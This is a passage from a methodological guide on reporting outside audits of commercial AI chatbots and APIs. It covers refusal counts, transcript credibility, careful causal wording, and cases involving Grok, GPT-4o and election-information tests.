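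Scarso and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 Chat gave the ethnonationalist statement an average rating of 17.5 in November 2025. They note that this average covers only 14 of the 20 runs because the model refused in the other six. Counting each refusal as a zero would lower the average to 12.3, but a refusal isn't a rating. Reporting six refusals and 14 ratings with an average of 17.5 is clearer.

Malformed answers can also distort a comparison if they are more common in one group than another. In Facchini's study, only 251 of the 248,400 answers (about one in a thousand) broke the required format, but in one model's run they clustered on particular founders and hours. Discarding them would have removed mainly minority names, less prestigious universities and late requests, and made that model's preference for elite universities look larger. Facchini instead used one fixed rule to recover the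 decision from each malformed answer, and an independent recoding of all 251 gave the same results.

### Making a transcript credible

A screenshot is weak evidence by itself because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. A log file is just as easy to edit, but a tester can make later tampering detectable by hashing the complete log on the day of the test and posting the hash publicly with a date.

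The hash doesn't prove that the vendor produced the text, because a forger can hash an invented transcript too. Request IDs are better evidence of that, since the vendor can look them up. In the dispute over Claude Code, Boris Cherny used session IDs to find one user's requests and rule out the lower effort setting as the cause. A link to a conversation on the vendor's site is harder to forge than a screenshot, though it may leave out stored memory or custom instructions.

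Billing records are a useful fallback. For three of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, the input-token totals in the vendors' billing records for that month were within a few percent of Facchini's own. The records support the claim that Facchini called those models then, although they don't show which weights produced the responses.

Vendors edit their web pages, so testers should archive any changelog, policy or model page they rely on. Abraham and Bucknall kept the address, access date and exact wording for more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where a page had changed, they used Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months before they scored the companies. Testers should also date any claim that a vendor published nothing about a change, since the vendor may publish something later.

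A second observer helps most by sending the same prompts from an unrelated account during the same hour. If the behaviour appears there too, the first report is less likely to be forged or to reflect a quirk of one account. Someone who only watches the first tester's screen can confirm that the transcript is genuine, but not that other users would get the same answer.

Readers also need to know how many other tests the tester ran. Facchini logged trial requests separately and fixed the plan for the last study before sending its first request. The paper lists several ways the analysis later departed from that plan, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured the result.

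### Choosing the words

The vaccine test from earlier, with 3 refusals in 100 questions in August and 12 in October, can support some of these statements but not others:

| Wording | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "occurred" | One complete, authentic log | The service refused this question on October 5 |
| "occurred at this rate in this test" | All prompts and runs, a scoring rule and an interval | It refused 12 of 100 questions |
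| "differed between these dates or surfaces" | Comparable tests and a difference larger than ordinary variation | It refused 3 of 100 in August and 12 of 100 in October |
| "is consistent with" | A prediction that the results match, and the main rival explanations | The rise is consistent with a new filter or new weights |
| "was caused by" | A controlled change, attestation or the vendor's records | The new filter caused the rise |

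A tester who never saw a behaviour should report the number of runs and the highest rate consistent with those runs, instead of writing that the behaviour does not happen.

The phrase "is consistent with" is easy to misuse because almost any result is consistent with several causes. If a report describes a rise in refusals only as consistent with a stricter filter, many readers will take the filter to be the cause. Naming another possible cause in the same sentence, such as new weights, makes that misreading less likely.

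Outside testers can make causal claims about things they control. Facchini changed only the founder's university in the prompt, so it is fair to write that the university affected the amount in this test. The test does not show whether the weights or a hidden instruction produced that effect, because Facchini could not vary either one.

To show that a filter caused a rise in refusals, someone has to run the same requests with and without it, which usually only the vendor can do. Attestation can show that the weights changed between August and October, but a tester would still have to run both versions under the same conditions to show that the new one refuses more often. The vendor's routing logs could show which configuration answered each request. If the vendor supplies only a summary of its logs, the tester should attribute the explanation to the vendor, as in "The company said that a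 new filter caused the rise."

### Rival explanations

A tester can list rival explanations by following the request from their computer to the vendor and back. The tester's program comes first, since it may have sent the wrong prompt or misread the answer. A proxy or reseller may also have altered the request. The next candidates are the account, the system prompt, the filters, the routing, the weights and the settings.

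The tester should write down what else would be true if each explanation were correct, then check. For instance, if a new filter caused a rise in refusals, the rise should not begin before the filter's start date, and many of the new refusals may share the same wording. The tester should keep an explanation on the list until evidence counts against it, even if they find it unlikely.

### "Overnight"

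Scarso and colleagues write that a silent patch changed Grok's behaviour "overnight". Their first measurement period ended on November 3, 2025, and the next began on November 8, so the change could have happened on any day in between, or gradually. The researchers connect it to a change in the system prompt because on November 7 Elon Musk reposted a message that cited internal sources at xAI.

They do not mention another possible cause. xAI's announcement *Grok 4.1* (November 17, 2025) describes a "silent rollout" between November 1 and 14, in which xAI sent a growing share of real traffic on grok.com, X and its phone apps to early Grok 4.1 builds. The rollout overlapped the last three days of the first measurement period and all of the second. It would also explain why the API ratings did not change, since VentureBeat reports that Grok 4.1 was not available through xAI's public API at launch.

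The rollout does not easily explain why every website rating in the second period fell between 70 and 75, because xAI was still sending part of its traffic to the older model. If half of all requests had gone to the new build at random, the chance of ten in a row reaching it would have been about one in a thousand. But if xAI had assigned half of all accounts to the new build, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both accounts Scarso and colleagues used for each model received it.

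Their existing data could help test whether the rollout affected the ratings. If the high website ratings in the first period all came on or after November 1, the rollout becomes a more likely cause. If high ratings were just as common in October, the rollout can't explain the first period's high ratings, though it may still explain the later change.

The claim could be rewritten like this:

> On the website, Grok 4's average rating of the statement was 33.2 between October 27 and November 3, 2025, and 71.0 between November 8 and 11. Through the API, the average was 24.8 in both periods. There were no measurements from November 4 to 7. On November 7, Elon Musk reposted a message describing a new system prompt, and xAI gradually released early Grok 4.1 builds from November 1 to 14. Either could explain the rise in the website average, but the measurements do not show which, if either, caused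 it.

This version keeps the most important results, which are how large the change was and that it appeared only on the website. It leaves out the claims about exact timing and a single cause, for which the study had no good evidence.

### "The only plausible explanation"

Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation" for the collapse in GPT-4o's results, because the procedure and the model identifier were the same in May and June 2026. But the identifier shows only which model Liu requested from the proxy api2d, not which model produced the responses.

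Liu also stresses the size of the difference, with a p-value below 0.0001. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't help determine whether the cause was an update by OpenAI, a fault at the proxy or an error in Liu's program.

Other results in the same paper make the program a more plausible cause. Exact zeros also appeared in about 25 of 30 runs with a Qwen model as the judge, and in about 29 of 30 runs with DeepSeek's model judging its own answers. An update to GPT-4o can't explain those zeros. Liu suggests that DeepSeek's model may have been unable to tell better answers from worse ones, which is possible, but an error in the shared program could affect all three judges.

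A more careful version would be:

> Eight runs in May 2026 requested gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through the proxy api2d and gave an average effect of 1.176. Eight runs in June with the same procedure, identifier and proxy all gave exactly zero. On June 27, five runs through another service, DMXAPI, averaged 1.254. The cause of the zeros is unknown. It may have been a fault or substitution at api2d, an error in reading the judge's replies, or a change by OpenAI that was no longer in effect on June 27.

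Other researchers can still learn from the rewritten claim that a result obtained with a commercial model as judge may not hold for a month. The claim no longer includes an accusation against OpenAI about something the study could not observe.

### Questions for the vendor

Before publishing, a tester should ask the vendor about specific dates and components. A general question, such as whether the company has changed its model recently, invites a general answer about constant improvement. In the Grok case, Scarso and colleagues could have asked xAI:

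- Did the system prompt on the Grok website change between November 3 and 8, 2025, and if so, when?
- What share of requests from free accounts went to Grok 4.1 builds on each day from November 8 to 11?
- Did xAI assign the new builds to single requests or to whole accounts?
- Did either change affect requests to grok-4 through the API?

The tester should send these questions after the last request of the test, include times and request IDs, and give the vendor a fixed period to reply. It is sensible to hold back some of the prompts. If the vendor says it has fixed the problem, the tester can use these unseen prompts to check whether the fix works beyond the published examples.

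The report should present a vendor's answer as the vendor's claim, alongside any records the vendor sent with it. If the vendor doesn't answer, the report should say what the tester asked and when. It shouldn't treat silence as an admission, since the company may have missed the message or have a policy of not commenting.

### "The API is not the product"

Companies often reply that a study tested the API instead of the product people use. The best-known dispute of this kind followed a test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, more than 40 election officials and AI experts met in January 2024 and put 26 questions to five models through their APIs. Of the 130 answers, 51% were inaccurate according to a majority of raters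 and 63% according to at least one rater, so the rating rule alone changes the figure by 12 points.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, not Llama 2, which is a model for developers. He said Meta AI had answered most of the same prompts by directing people to official sources. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot.

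Neither company disputed that its API had returned the recorded answers. Those answers could matter to voters, because developers build public services on APIs. Proof News points out, for example, that the chatbots Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2. Meta's word "meaningless" is therefore too strong, but Meta was right that the test did not measure Meta AI.

*Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how Proof News then put six of the questions to the free versions of four chatbots in March 2024. Meta AI always linked to a government page about voting, and Gemini always suggested a Google search. These answers were not very informative but were not inaccurate, so both companies' replies held up for these questions. ChatGPT and Claude never recommended the voter information sites that their companies had promised to send people to. Anthropic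 said that bugs had delayed its feature, and OpenAI did not comment.

In March, ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better than the APIs had in January. Through the API, GPT-4 had wrongly said that people could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, while both chatbots correctly said that Texas prohibits such clothing near polling places. The chatbots' extra safeguards could explain the improvement, but so could other differences between the tests. Two months had passed, and the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Proof News had also given the companies these questions in advance, so they could have corrected the answers.

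A cleaner test would send the same prompts to the API and the chatbot on the same day, with the same model where possible, and include prompts the company has not seen. Companies can make this difficult. When AlgorithmWatch studied answers about German state elections, technical restrictions prevented it from collecting them automatically from the Gemini and ChatGPT websites. Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the one in Brandenburg. In the browser, Gemini blocked questions about the elections very effectively.

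An accurate headline claim for the January test would be that five models, reached through their APIs, gave inaccurate answers to about half of 26 election questions. People who discussed the test often made broader claims. One of the officials said that "the chatbots are not ready for prime time" for detailed election information, although nobody had tested a consumer chatbot that day. Proof News states that its sample is small and that chatbots might perform differently. It also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can check them.

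### "The model has since changed"

Companies also reply that a newer version behaves better. Google said this about Gemini, and OpenAI did too in 2025, after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested GPT-5. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 63 of 120 cases, compared with 52 of 120 for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that CCDH had used the API and that the results did not reflect improvements made to ChatGPT in early October, including a new version of GPT-5 and automatic routing to safer models.

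This reply also does not refute the original result for the version CCDH tested. But it limits what CCDH can say about current behavior, and the tester should take it seriously if the vendor names the change and its date. OpenAI gave both in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which records an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

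If that reduction applied fully to CCDH's prompts, a retest on ChatGPT would find between 13 and 22 harmful answers instead of 63. If it still found about 60, the update would have done little for this kind of prompt, whatever OpenAI's own tests showed. A retest through the API would measure something different, because the update was to ChatGPT and may not have reached developers.

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that the upgrade, GPT-5, "generates even more potential harm" than the older model. CCDH's test is weak evidence for this, a problem that neither reply mentions. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and the older model gave 52, a difference of 9 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower for GPT-5 to 22 points higher. The test is still good evidence that both models often gave harmful answers to these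 prompts.

### What reporting guides leave out

Several reporting guides exist for related kinds of work. Abraham and Bucknall describe STREAM as a standard for reporting tests of what frontier models can do, and Audit Cards as a structured way to report the context and methods of an evaluation. CHART is a checklist for studies of health chatbots. Such guides make it easier to notice when a report omits its prompts or scoring rules. However, testers who follow a guide can still report only the information they have.

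Gorijavolu and colleagues compare testing a health chatbot with running a clinical trial. Researchers running a trial have to specify the drug's formulation and dose or the version of the device, but those testing a chatbot usually can't specify the equivalent. Two chatbot studies could fill in the same checklist identically and still have tested different configurations.

Abraham and Bucknall partly address this problem by asking whether an evaluation gives a unique identifier for what it tested, whether the API still serves that identifier, and whether the report gives enough detail for others to repeat the test. They designed these conditions for vendors' safety reports, but outside testers can apply them to their own work. A test of "Claude" fails the first condition because the name doesn't identify a specific model, and a test of a retired snapshot fails the second because the API no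 longer serves it.

Even a report that meets all three conditions may describe a service that has since changed, as Facchini's repeated test of GPT-4.1 shows. Testers should therefore add a short list of what the vendor did not disclose, such as the system prompt, filters and routing rules, and avoid any conclusion that depends on those items.

### When to date, re-run or withdraw a finding

Every sentence that states a finding about a commercial service should include the dates of the observation. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Findings should therefore be written in the past tense, because "the service refused 12 of 100 questions on October 5" remains true after an update, while "the service refuses 12% of vaccine questions" may not.

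A tester who wants to describe the current service should repeat the test shortly before publication. In Facchini's study, Claude Fable 5.1's results changed within five weeks while its name stayed the same. It is also worth repeating the test when a changelog records a relevant change, when an alias moves to another snapshot, or when the vendor says it has fixed the problem. If the new result differs, the tester should publish both with their dates, because the later result does not show that the earlier one was wrong.

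A tester should withdraw a result only if it was never accurate, such as when the transcript was false, a forgotten custom instruction produced the behaviour, or the program misread the answers. For example, if Liu's logs showed that the program could not read the judge's replies in June, the zeros would not be evidence about GPT-4o and Liu should withdraw them. If the replies were readable, the zeros would still be valid measurements of what api2d returned.

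Often only the explanation needs correcting. The 2023 study of GPT-4 recorded real changes in the answers, even though its first version could not show a loss of mathematical ability. Similarly, Scarso and colleagues could remove "overnight" from their report on Grok and mention the Grok 4.1 rollout without changing any measurements.
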